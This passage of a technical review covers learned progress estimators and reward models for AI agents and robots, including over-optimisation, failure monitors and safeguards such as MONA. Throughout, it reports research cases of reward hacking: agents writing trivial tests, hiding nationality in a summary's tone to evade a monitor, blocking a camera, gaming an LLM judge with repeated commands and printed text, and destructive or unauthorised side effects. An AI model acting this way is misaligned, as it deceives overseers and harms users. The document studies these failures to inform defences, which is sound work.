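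| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Real task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The figures average five training runs each for Robometer and real completion, and three for RoboReward. Both learned rewards made the robot better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. Before training, the robot achieved little in most of its failed runs. Training turned some of these failures into successes and others into wrong actions, which can do more damage than inaction.

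The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials of each version, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with real completion. The success rate also rose from 10.8% before training, to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with real completion.

Testing Robometer's overall accuracy in advance would not have revealed the problem. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer run, which is little better than chance. Other failures were easy to recognise and almost five times as common, so they dominated the average. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. It detected that the robot was opening a drawer but not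 whether it was the right one.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the expected score r minus β times a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The best policy then multiplies the old probability of each run by

e^(r/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and, by subtraction, about 0.18 for other failures. If every run received the average score for its type, β = 0.5 would raise success from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both increase at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though successes score highest.

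Gentle training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher on average than the runs it can replace. Stronger training favours the outcome with the most runs at the very top of the score range. In two training runs with a method that concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell. Rising success early in training can therefore be the first stage of over-optimisation.

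The researchers tested the rule on another task, making their predictions before training. A robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube. It chose a cube by position, so each wrong stack took the place of a right one. Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took the cube from the second position, whichever cube was there. With the wrong cube in that position, the rule predicted more mistakes, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero. An estimator tested in only one arrangement could therefore pass, even though training against it in the other would produce the wrong behaviour.

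### Why imperfect estimates can still help

Agents can still improve when the estimator they are trained against makes errors. Choudhury's agent improved by 23 percentage points over three rounds, and robots learned 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as their only reward. *RoboReward* (2026) found that robots learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success-or-failure score. Dividing progress into five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

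A learned reward can do better than checking the final answer. Once Rahman and colleagues required a single answer with nothing after it, their best reward model raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a reward for correct final answers. The learned reward used only the reward model's final verdict, so this is stronger evidence for a learned judge of finished work than for step-by-step progress scores. A version that used the judgements of individual steps to decide which ones to reinforce did better still on three of the benchmarks, with 44.0% against 41.1%. However, it led to the same inflation unless the number of steps was penalised.

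These successes also depended on limits to the optimisation. Choudhury penalised large changes to the policy, retrained the estimator in each round and finally kept the policy that performed best on validation tasks. Without a way to measure performance, a developer would not know when to stop optimising.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some wrong rewards are harmless and others speed up learning. They analyse policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, for an agent that chooses one complete output at a time. In the simplest version, every output has a number that determines its probability, and training changes that number at the rate

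probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward).

Training makes an output more likely only if its reward is above the current average. Overrating a bad output is therefore usually harmless if its score remains below the average at the start of training. This is consistent with the results of Luo and colleagues, whose robot learned to open the wrong drawer because those runs scored 0.61 when the average was 0.32. Some errors may also matter less as an agent improves. If the average rose above 0.61, training would make a typical wrong-drawer run less likely, although it could still reinforce runs with unusually high scores.

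Underrating a mediocre output can help training reach the best one. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The formula gives a rate of 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so training strengthens the mediocre output about 17 times as fast. The agent can then get stuck on the mediocre output, and Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If the mediocre output wrongly gets a reward of −1, only the best output is above average, and training moves towards it directly.

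Partial credit needs care even when it accurately reflects how much of the work is done. Researchers trained a small language model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When the instructions were similarly difficult, either reward tended to work. Partial credit also sometimes succeeded where the stricter reward failed, so the difference in difficulty doesn't by itself determine which reward is better.

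The theory also identifies two harmful kinds of error. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, training can lead to reward hacking. If a bad output scores above average but below the best, the agent can get stuck on it for a long time. States that the estimator wrongly rates as close to completion can cause either problem, depending on how high they score.

Shang and colleagues used these distinctions to design an accuracy test that ignores some of the errors their theory classes as harmless. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked whether the test predicted which reward model would help most. The test usually predicted this better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with the real improvement stayed below 0.4.

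The proofs assume a single task, exactly computed training updates and a simple kind of policy. They don't cover an agent whose early actions determine which states it can reach later. One result shows that wrong rewards for sufficiently unlikely outputs hardly affect training, which seems to offer protection against rare falsely close states. But the maximum probability that the proof allows for those outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee is weakest for long training runs.

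## Watching a running agent with a progress estimate

When a progress estimator only monitors an agent and isn't used to train it, the agent has no incentive to seek out states that the estimator misjudges. The estimator still misses some failures, and the value of an alarm depends on how often runs fail and what people can do in response.

### From scores to alarms

Progress monitors differ in the evidence they use. Robometer samples frames from the video so far, always including the first and the latest. The model in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* processes clips of a few seconds and keeps a written record of completed steps, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole video. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer through its screen. It uses only externally visible behaviour, and it found that agents' own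 reports were a poor sign of failure.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit a linear formula that predicts the fraction of a run remaining from a robot policy's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes while choosing an action. They fit it using only successful runs. The formula takes about 0.03 milliseconds to evaluate, while Robometer takes about 550 milliseconds.

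An alarm for any low score would go off at the start of every run, so Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the estimate with a schedule:

lag = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where t is the number of steps so far and μ is the average length of a successful run. If μ is 100, the schedule expects 0.4 of the run to remain at step 60. An estimate of 0.7 gives a lag of 0.3, and an alarm if the threshold is lower. By step 150 the expected fraction is −0.5, so the lag is 0.5 even if the estimate shows the task as finished. Failed runs tend to last until the time limit, so the clock alone may explain some of this monitor's accuracy.

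Another rule detects stalls. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026), the alarm goes off if estimated progress has stopped rising over a window of eight samples, three times in a row. This caught 95% of stalls with 7% false alarms on recorded runs, though the developers used the same runs to set the threshold. Looking for surprising images didn't work, because a stalled robot's next image is almost identical to the last and so easy to predict.

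Checking a run more often makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a good run with 64 checks has a 47% chance of at least one. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a sequential statistical test that limits the false-alarm rate for the whole run.

A monitor can also look accurate because it identifies hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor for software-repair tasks that uses only facts known before the agent starts. It distinguishes successes from failures about as well as some systems that read most of the run. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed run, it ranks them correctly 84% of the time. Such a predictor cannot show an overseer that a particular run has gone wrong. A fairer test compares several runs of the same agent on the same task.

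### Robometer's failure detection

*Robometer* trains a model on more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms and from people. On expert demonstrations, the model learns to predict percentage complete, using labels based on elapsed time. Failed runs have no such labels, so the model learns from them by predicting which of two videos shows an instruction carried out better. The pairs contrast a successful run with a failed one, the instructed task with a different task, or a normal clip with a partly rewound one.

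These comparisons matter for a monitor because it has to separate good runs from bad ones. In scenes outside the training data, Kendall's τ between the final scores and the true quality of the runs was 0.31 with progress labels alone. It rose to 0.54 with comparisons and to 0.64 when the comparisons included failed runs.

To detect failures, the developers calculate the correlation between progress and time over a sliding window, usually of five samples. An alarm goes off when the correlation drops below −0.5. Suppose the scores are 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and then the robot drops an object and the score falls to 0.10. The correlation is now −0.48, just above the threshold. If the next score is also 0.10, the correlation falls to −0.79 and the alarm goes off.

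The correlation measures the direction of change, not its size, so a steady slide from 0.60 to 0.59 also triggers the alarm. The rule works less well for plateaus. The correlation is undefined when the score is perfectly flat, and if the score varies randomly around a flat line, about one window in five will cross the threshold by chance.

The developers describe three categories of failure:

- **Irreversible failures**, such as drops and spills, make the score rise and then fall sharply.
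- **Insufficient progress** means that the robot stalls, oscillates or stops early, so the score levels off or wavers.
- **Semantic failures** are smooth movements that don't follow the instruction, and the score stays low throughout.

Robometer was tested as a monitor on 100 runs of a real robot arm across seven tasks, without being adjusted to them. Seventy of the runs had failed, half irreversibly and half through insufficient progress. Averaged over the tasks, Robometer caught 77% of the failures and wrongly flagged 30% of the successes. GPT-5 mini raised no false alarms but caught only 20% of the failures. Robometer also had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. It scored 0.81, but a monitor that flagged all 100 runs would score slightly higher, at 0.82.

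Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Robometer separately on six simulated tasks, with the threshold set to flag 5% of successful runs. As released, it caught 33% of failures in total but only 8% by halfway through the run. After further training on successes and failures from those tasks, it caught 72% in total and 34% by halfway. The linear formula caught 64% in total and 19% by halfway. It did worse than guessing when a real robot poured coffee beans, possibly because spilled beans take up so little of the image.

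### How many alarms are real

Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs go wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of them and flags 10% of good runs. It catches 40 of the 50 bad runs and flags 95 of the 950 good ones. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are real.

The table applies published detection rates to the same 1,000 runs. The rates come from different tasks, so they don't show which monitor is best.

| Monitor | Bad runs caught, of 50 | Good runs flagged, of 950 | Alarms that are real |
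|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| *Robometer*, real robot arm | 39 | 285 | 12% |
| *Robometer* after further training, simulation | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| *CURA*, computer use | 21 | 63 | 25% |

In Robometer's own test, about 86% of the alarms were real because most of the runs had failed. With the same detection rates, 12% of alarms would be real when failures are rare.

A monitor with many false alarms can still save a reviewer time. The 135 flagged runs in the example contain 40 failures, while 135 runs chosen at random would contain about seven. But if the alarm stopped runs automatically, it would end 95 good runs along with the 40 bad ones.

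### What follows an alarm

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate when an alarm should trigger a fresh start. Let q be the chance that the current attempt will succeed if it continues, and p the chance that a new attempt will succeed with the remaining budget. If the monitor flags a share τ of failures and a share φ of successes, restarting after every alarm changes the success rate by

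(1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p).

The first term counts failures that the restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that it ruins. If half of all attempts fail and the monitor is 90% accurate on both failures and successes, restarting lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points when p is 0 and raises it by 35 when p is 0.8. Restarting helps only if p is higher than the share of alarms that are false. In the example with 1,000 runs, a new attempt must succeed more than 70% of the time. Late alarms make this harder because they leave less of the budget for the new attempt.

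Jain and Vedam also simulated restarts using recorded attempts at software-repair tasks, with a fixed limit of 16 model calls instead of a learned monitor. Restarting at the limit raised one model's success rate by 2.3 points, all from a single failed attempt. It lowered another model's rate by 42 points because that model often needed more than 16 calls. With only five attempts per task and model, none of the 103 comparisons had enough data to show whether restarting or continuing was better.

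When restarting a run is impossible or wasteful, a stronger model or a person can take over. *CURA*'s alarms came a median of 31 steps before the end of the failed runs it caught. Handing 38 runs to a stronger model after an alarm rescued 23 of 70 failures. A person who takes over also needs to know what went wrong, so *PrefixGuard* (2026) aims to identify the actions and unmet conditions worth inspecting.

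An alarm helps only if the response to it fixes the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In a third of them, something detected the fault during the run, but the response never removed it.

Intervening also makes it harder to measure the monitor's accuracy. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, an alarm isn't false just because someone then prevented the failure. If a person helps after every alarm, the outcomes no longer show which of those runs would have succeeded without help.

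### Telling a setback from a failure

*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues for separate progress and failure scores, using the example of a robot inserting a misaligned connector. Pushing the connector towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it. The robot is more likely to succeed if it pulls the connector back to realign it, even though this looks like a setback. The progress score depends on what the robot has done so far. The failure score also depends on the action the robot is about to take, and estimates the risk that the task will fail if the robot takes this action and then follows its current policy for the remaining time.

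On simulated tasks outside the training data, the failure score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 69% when the score was computed from only the first half of each run.

Tan and colleagues use FIERCE's failure score as a penalty during training, alongside potential-based shaping and a reward for real success, not as a runtime alarm. In two tasks on a real robot, average success was 92% with the penalty and 85% without it, from one training run per task. Like other estimates tied to one policy, the failure score goes out of date as the robot learns. Success fell to 86% when the estimator was not regularly retrained. A monitor based on such a score would need the same retraining.

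Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, use a single score that can get worse and then recover. *Liveness* refers to whether a system ever reaches its goal. The value is −1 at the goal and approaches 1 if the robot will never get there:

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ min[l(s), V(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, γ is a discount, and l(s) is −1 at the goal and 1 elsewhere. A state k steps before success has value 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.81 at 10 steps and 0.27 at 100 steps.

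With these labels alone, every state in a run that times out gets the value 1, even if the robot was about to succeed. Wang and colleagues therefore first learn values from successful runs, then train with those values in place of l(s). If a state in a timed-out run resembles one that was 30 steps from success, it gets a similar value, which also improves the values of the states before it.

In one recorded run, the value improved when the robot picked up a bowl, worsened sharply when the bowl slipped, and improved again when the robot recovered it. In three tasks, the method was better than four alternatives at recognising that successful runs would finish in time, but consistently the worst at recognising runs that would time out, because some hopeless states look like states from successful runs. The method may suit a developer who wants to evaluate a policy fairly, but a monitor that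 relied on it would miss more failures than one using the alternatives.

### Failures that raise no alarm

A state that wrongly appears close to the goal looks like progress, so it doesn't trigger an alarm. In the three-block puzzle, an alarm set to go off when the count rises does so one move after the agent puts B on C too early. If glue makes the tower a dead end, a stall rule reacts only after the damage is permanent.

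*Robometer* reports a real case in which RoboReward decided when the robot with the toy corn had completed each stage of its task. RoboReward often passed runs in which the corn had landed near the pot instead of in it, so the robot went on to put the lid on. The Robometer model rarely made this mistake, but it has similar trouble with the robot that opens the wrong drawer. An alarm threshold strict enough to catch those runs would also flag nearly as many successful ones. Missing context can also hide a failure.

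Even a perfect progress estimate would not reveal that an agent is reaching its goal by a harmful route. If an agent deletes data it should keep, neither the cost-to-go nor the value function gets worse unless the task needs that data or the goal test checks for it.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without adding the same lines twice if it is run again. The agent meets this last requirement by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to change. The merged file is correct, so the task test passes. Emptying the second file brings the agent closer to passing, so an accurate progress score should rise.

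The leading agents Chen and colleagues tested completed 95% of such tasks, but only 37% without the harm in question. These figures don't measure how common such harm is, because the researchers adjusted ordinary tasks until a weaker agent completed them harmfully, then kept the best 150 of 1,046 examples.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks designed to contain traps. It compared every change an agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also did something unauthorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Excluding ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first, the figure was 4.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 would get about the same estimated chance of success, since each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but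 they made unauthorised changes in 24% and 7.5% of runs respectively.

Detecting side effects therefore requires a separate measurement. The *Robometer* paper says that the model is not trained to predict safety-critical states, and suggests adding a separate output for them.

### When a monitor becomes a reward

An agent that never learns from the monitor reaches states the monitor misjudges only as often as its ordinary behaviour leads there, so the monitor avoids the over-optimisation that a reward can cause. This advantage disappears if the alarms influence what the agent learns. Suppose developers train an agent to imitate only its unflagged runs. At first, 20% of runs succeed, 20% fail in a way the monitor can't distinguish from success, and 60% fail visibly. The monitor passes 90% of the first two kinds and 20% of the visible failures. If the agent reproduces the mix of runs it learns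 from, after two rounds 47% of runs succeed, 47% fail invisibly and 7% fail visibly. Invisible failures have more than doubled, although nobody used the score as a reward.

As with any imperfect checker, selection can have this effect without training. If a program restarts the agent until a run raises no alarm, the monitor from the alarm example reduces the failure rate from 5% of all attempts to about 1% of accepted runs. But on a task where 95% of attempts fail, 81% of accepted runs would be failures. Similar pressure arises when developers choose between versions of an agent by their alarm rates, or when an agent can see the score during a run and adjust its behaviour to raise it.

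## Safeguards and alternatives

A program that restarts an agent until a monitor raises no alarm can accept mostly failures, because the monitor sometimes passes bad work. If the final check never passes bad work, the same program can rely on a poor progress estimate and still return only correct results.

### An exact final check

Theorem proving has a check that does not depend on the progress estimate. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which uses a learned estimate of the remaining steps to guide its search for proofs in Lean. Lean then checks whether a proof is valid. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a companion geometry program solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the silver-medal standard. *LeanProgress* also uses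 its estimate to guide the search and relies on Lean to check the proof. It also displays the estimate to people who write proofs with LeanCopilot, a tool that suggests the next step.

A bad estimate can waste time or use up the budget before the search finds a proof, but it cannot make an exact checker accept an invalid proof. In the earlier example, with 100 options and a 1% rate of falsely close ones, the highest-scoring option was falsely close 63% of the time. If the checker tests the options in order of score, it rejects one falsely close option on average and then accepts a correct one.

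Lean's proof check protects the final result more than it protects the agent's training. *LeanProgress* suggests using the predicted number of remaining steps as a reward for reinforcement learning. Lean would still reject every invalid proof, but the agent could learn to reach unfinished proofs that the predictor wrongly rates as nearly complete. Someone also has to translate the problem into Lean, and Lean will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

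Most agent tasks have no equivalent of the Lean proof checker. A formal statement defines exactly what a proof must establish, but nobody has a formal definition of a well-folded shirt or a useful research report. A software test suite tries only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a faulty program can pass, and the agent may be able to edit the tests. A faulty proof can also be rejected without side effects, whereas a check on a completed booking comes after the agent has spent the money.

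### Retraining and limits on drift

Without an exact check, developers can retrain the estimator on the agent's latest runs, as both Choudhury and Amin et al. do. This addresses errors in states missing from the original data. Success dropped without retraining in the FIERCE experiments, which supports this approach. But retraining only helps if the new labels are right. If the agent has learned to cheat the goal test, its new runs count as successes, and the estimator learns to score the cheating highly.

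People can look for such cases and correct them, but they will miss some. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that repeated fixes are likely to leave the exploits that are hardest to catch. Suppose a training environment has 50 obvious flaws and 50 subtle ones. In each round of checks, developers have a 90% chance of finding each remaining obvious flaw and a 10% chance of finding each remaining subtle one. They find about 50 flaws in the first round and about four in the fourth. They might conclude that they have almost finished, although more than 30 subtle flaws remain.

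Another remedy is to keep the agent close to its original policy, where the estimator has been reliable. Developers usually penalise the difference between the agent's current and original policies with strength β, so the formula from the wrong-drawer experiment applies, which weights a run that scores r by e^(r/β). Suppose one exploit has an original probability of one in a million and scores 1, while everything else scores 0. Its probability rises to about seven in a million with β = 0.5, to 2% with β = 0.1, and to more than 99% with β = 0.05.

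A strong penalty can therefore keep a rare exploit rare, but it holds back an equally rare good strategy just as much. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the distance between two policies is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Deleting the wrong database may take only one unusual action. Small changes also compound over a long task. If training makes each of 64 actions 10% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 450 times as likely. Developers still need some measure of real success to choose β or to decide when to stop training.

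Farquhar and colleagues also discuss quantilisation, which Taylor proposed in 2015. The agent picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of what its original policy would produce, instead of taking the highest-scoring option. In the example with 20% successes and 1% falsely close options, picking from the top tenth gives a falsely close option 10% of the time, however many options the agent compares. Picking from the top hundredth always gives one. The method works only if developers choose a suitable fraction, which requires knowing roughly how common the errors are.

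### Known correct states in place of learned scores

Hu and colleagues avoid a learned estimator by building each task backwards from its answer. A program generates a complete, correct dataset, such as a shop's customers, products and sales, and saves it as ordinary files. It then damages the files, for instance by duplicating some entries and removing others, and records the changes. The agent has to repair the damage and build a clean database. Since the program has the correct result of every stage, it can compare the agent's files with those results after each turn.

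The score for a state s is

Φ(s) = Σ w_v × (lowest score among stage v and all its prerequisites),

where the weights w_v add up to 1. An agent therefore gets no credit for a late stage built on missing or faulty earlier work. In the three-block puzzle, the stages could be "C on the table", "B on C" and "A on B", each requiring the one before. The start then scores 0, and so does the tower B on C on A, because C is not on the table. Moving C to the table scores one third. The agent no longer gains anything from the wrong first move, but only because someone who knew the solution specified the order.

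Before using a task, the developers run 14 attempts to cheat the score, all of which must get zero. The score must also rise steadily over the course of a reference solution, and the programs that measure progress and final success must not share code, so that a bug in one doesn't affect the other.

A run earns 1 for passing plus 0.25 × Φ for its final state. Unlike correct potential-based shaping, this reward keeps partial credit for failed runs, which lets the agent learn from a group with no successes. A passing run always earns more than a failed one, but a policy that never passes can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. An agent that always completes 90% of the work without passing averages 0.225, while one that passes 15% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages about 0.19.

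Hu and colleagues compared this reward with one for final success alone, using a 9-billion-parameter model. On a separate set of long computing and mathematics tasks, the average graded score was 0.29 with progress rewards and 0.25 without them. The score before training was also 0.25. The model solved 11% of the tasks at least once in five attempts with progress rewards and 6% without them, a difference of about one task. Progress rewards also roughly halved the computing time per training step. When the developers instead rewarded the agent for the level of Φ at every step, more runs filled their context window before the agent submitted its work.

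The evidence that the method improves training is therefore encouraging but thin. As a safeguard, the method avoids a learned estimator's errors wherever a program can generate the correct answer before the task starts. But a company that wants its real sales records repaired doesn't have the correct version, so an overseer can't calculate Φ once the trained agent is deployed there. The score also covers only the files it compares, not other changes the agent makes.

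### Formal conditions and penalty-only checks

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) checks intermediate work on tasks with no answer prepared in advance. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. A language model turns the plan into stages, each with formal conditions that must hold before and after it, and assigns every action to a stage. Lean or Python programs test the conditions that code can decide. A language model judges the others, so the part of the reward based on its judgments can still be wrong.

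The agent learned to exploit the judge. One condition required repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, but an agent could appear to meet it by running the same test command several times. The developers added simple coded checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. These checks can only lower the reward, so the agent cannot increase its reward by passing them. The table shows the reward for one action.

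| Final result | Stage conditions met | Stage conditions not met | Action breaks a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

Except for actions that break a check, every action in a successful run earns more than any action in a failed one. The stage rewards apply only to groups in which no attempts succeed or at least 75% do, because final results give the least useful comparison there. In other groups, the agent learns from the final result alone.

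After 30 training steps, an agent with 9 billion parameters solved 56.0% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, compared with 44.0% before training. When trained without the penalty-only checks, it solved 49.4% and repeated commands 67% more often than before training. With the checks, the repetition almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the checks work against the patterns on their list, but an agent could still find one that isn't listed.

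Another risk is that an agent that writes its own plan may choose stages that are easy to complete. In one example task, the share of completed stages rose from two of eight to five of five as training progressed, partly because the agent wrote fewer stages, though it also solved the task in the end. To limit the incentive to write easy plans, the developers base the reward for planning only on the final result.

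### MONA: one-step optimisation with foresighted approval

All these methods try to make the score more accurate, whereas MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) limits what an agent can learn from an inaccurate score. It addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines two or more steps to earn an undeserved reward that no single step could earn. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and later submit a program that only the weakened test would accept.

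Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in state s to maximise

r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

so the later reward for passing the weak test also reinforces the earlier step of weakening it. MONA maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training looks only one step ahead, and any longer-term planning has to come from the overseer's foresight. If the overseer sees no reason to weaken the test, the agent gets no reward for doing so, even if it would profit later. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the action as cheating.

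MONA's objective matches the λ = 0 case of Cheng and colleagues' method, with approval in place of their heuristic, but in MONA later outcomes never replace approval as the training signal.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the reward for the program back to the test-writing step. Across ten training runs of each method, the agent trained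 with MONA had lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The agent with ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality in its summaries. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and with suspicion for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored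 about 0.4 with or without the change.

In the third environment, an agent on a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. The agent could collect two rewards by first pushing one box in front of the camera and then putting both into the hole. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that does the task as intended, then added random errors of different sizes. With one-step optimisation and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box. With optimisation over more steps, the agent increasingly learned to block the camera. Less accurate approval made one-step agents fail more often, but optimising over a few steps could restore good performance without leading the agent to block the camera.

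The researchers designed these small experiments to contain a multi-step hack. The language models took only two steps per task, and the longer task was a simple grid. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but they don't test how well it would work for an agent that takes hundreds of actions on real websites.

MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could still write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. A robot could still hide an object from the camera to look successful, if one movement is enough. Developers therefore have to divide the task into steps small enough for the overseer to judge. An agent might also set up a hack by accident and then carry it out in one step.

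MONA's drawback is that the agent cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. Training on those players' approval would have discouraged the move. A web agent could also lose much simpler skills if its overseer mistook a necessary login for a detour. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform one that imitates an expert, because it may find actions that the expert would approve of but wouldn't have chosen. In 2025, the researchers advised developers to monitor existing systems more closely before accepting this limitation, and to save MONA for agents whose failures an overseer might not detect.

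### An outcome-trained estimator as the approval

Most progress estimators learn from outcomes, which MONA is meant to keep out of the approval signal. This makes them a questionable source of approval, even though they are convenient because they already score how useful a state is for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the highest expected later reward, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the task's original reward. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well, but if the original reward contains a loophole, the same theorem means that MONA will find the best way to exploit it.

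A real estimator usually predicts the results of a particular policy, not the best one, and this gives some temporary protection. Suppose an honest first step leads to an average reward of 0.6. If the agent weakens the tests instead, it exploits them with probability q and earns 1, or fails to exploit them and earns 0.4. An accurate estimator scores weakening the tests at

q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.6q.

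When q is 0.1, the score is 0.46 and the agent prefers the honest step. But one-step training still teaches the agent to exploit weak tests whenever it encounters them, because the reward is immediate. If q rises to 0.8 and the developers retrain the estimator on the agent's latest runs, the score becomes 0.88 and the agent learns to weaken the tests. Alternating between training the agent and retraining the estimator is a form of policy iteration, a standard way to find the policy with the highest long-term reward. Retraining the estimator, which helps against outdated estimates, therefore undoes MONA's protection.

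Freezing the estimator may not prevent this strategy. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval with the result a frozen copy of the model got when it completed the task. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to the tone without any further training. An estimator trained on such results would learn to predict them, so the agent should learn the same strategy again unless the estimator missed the connection between tone and outcome.

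Asking people to predict the outcome doesn't necessarily solve this. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, without saying that the agent was cheating. A learned estimator can make the same accurate and harmful forecast. To stay within MONA's rules, it would have to predict whether an informed person would consider the step useful, and be trained on judgements made before anyone sees the result. A general model asked directly about the step comes closer to this than a value function does. Its approval would predict reward less accurately, which is part of the protection.

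### What the estimator may read

An estimator can base its score on the state of the environment, such as files and database records, or on what the agent writes about its own work. The agent's writing is easy to use and often informative, but training on it can make it unreliable.

In MONA's loan environment, a penalty for mentioning nationality kept it out of the agent's summaries, but with ordinary training, nationality still influenced the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for antibiotic-resistant bacteria, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor cannot detect. UK AISI cites experiments by Baker and others in which some ways of supervising a model's process made its reward hacking harder to spot.

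A progress estimator that reads the agent's account could create the same pressure without any explicit penalty. Suppose an agent's score rises when it writes "three of the four invoices match". If the score is used as a reward, training reinforces that sentence whether or not the agent checked the invoices. If admitting a mistake lowers the score, training also makes such admissions rarer. The reward is then wrong, and the account no longer helps the overseer find out why.

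It is safer to calculate the reward from the environment and keep the agent's account for a monitor that has no influence on training. However, the reward can then miss useful information, because the account may explain why a step that looks like a setback is necessary. A log of the agent's actions can supply some of the missing history, but an agent that can use a terminal can add any text to the log by printing it. Without the penalty-only checks, the agent in *Lean4AgenticRL* used print commands to influence the judge. An estimator should therefore distinguish the output of a real test from text that the agent has printed.

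### Credit without a separate estimator

Developers who mainly want to know which actions mattered can sometimes do without a progress estimator. They can wait for the real outcome and then divide the credit for it among the actions.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, do this with a method called HCAPO. After a successful run, the program shows the agent's own language model the successful result and calculates how probable each action now appears. It divides this number by the average for the run:

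ρ_t = hindsight probability of action t / average hindsight probability.

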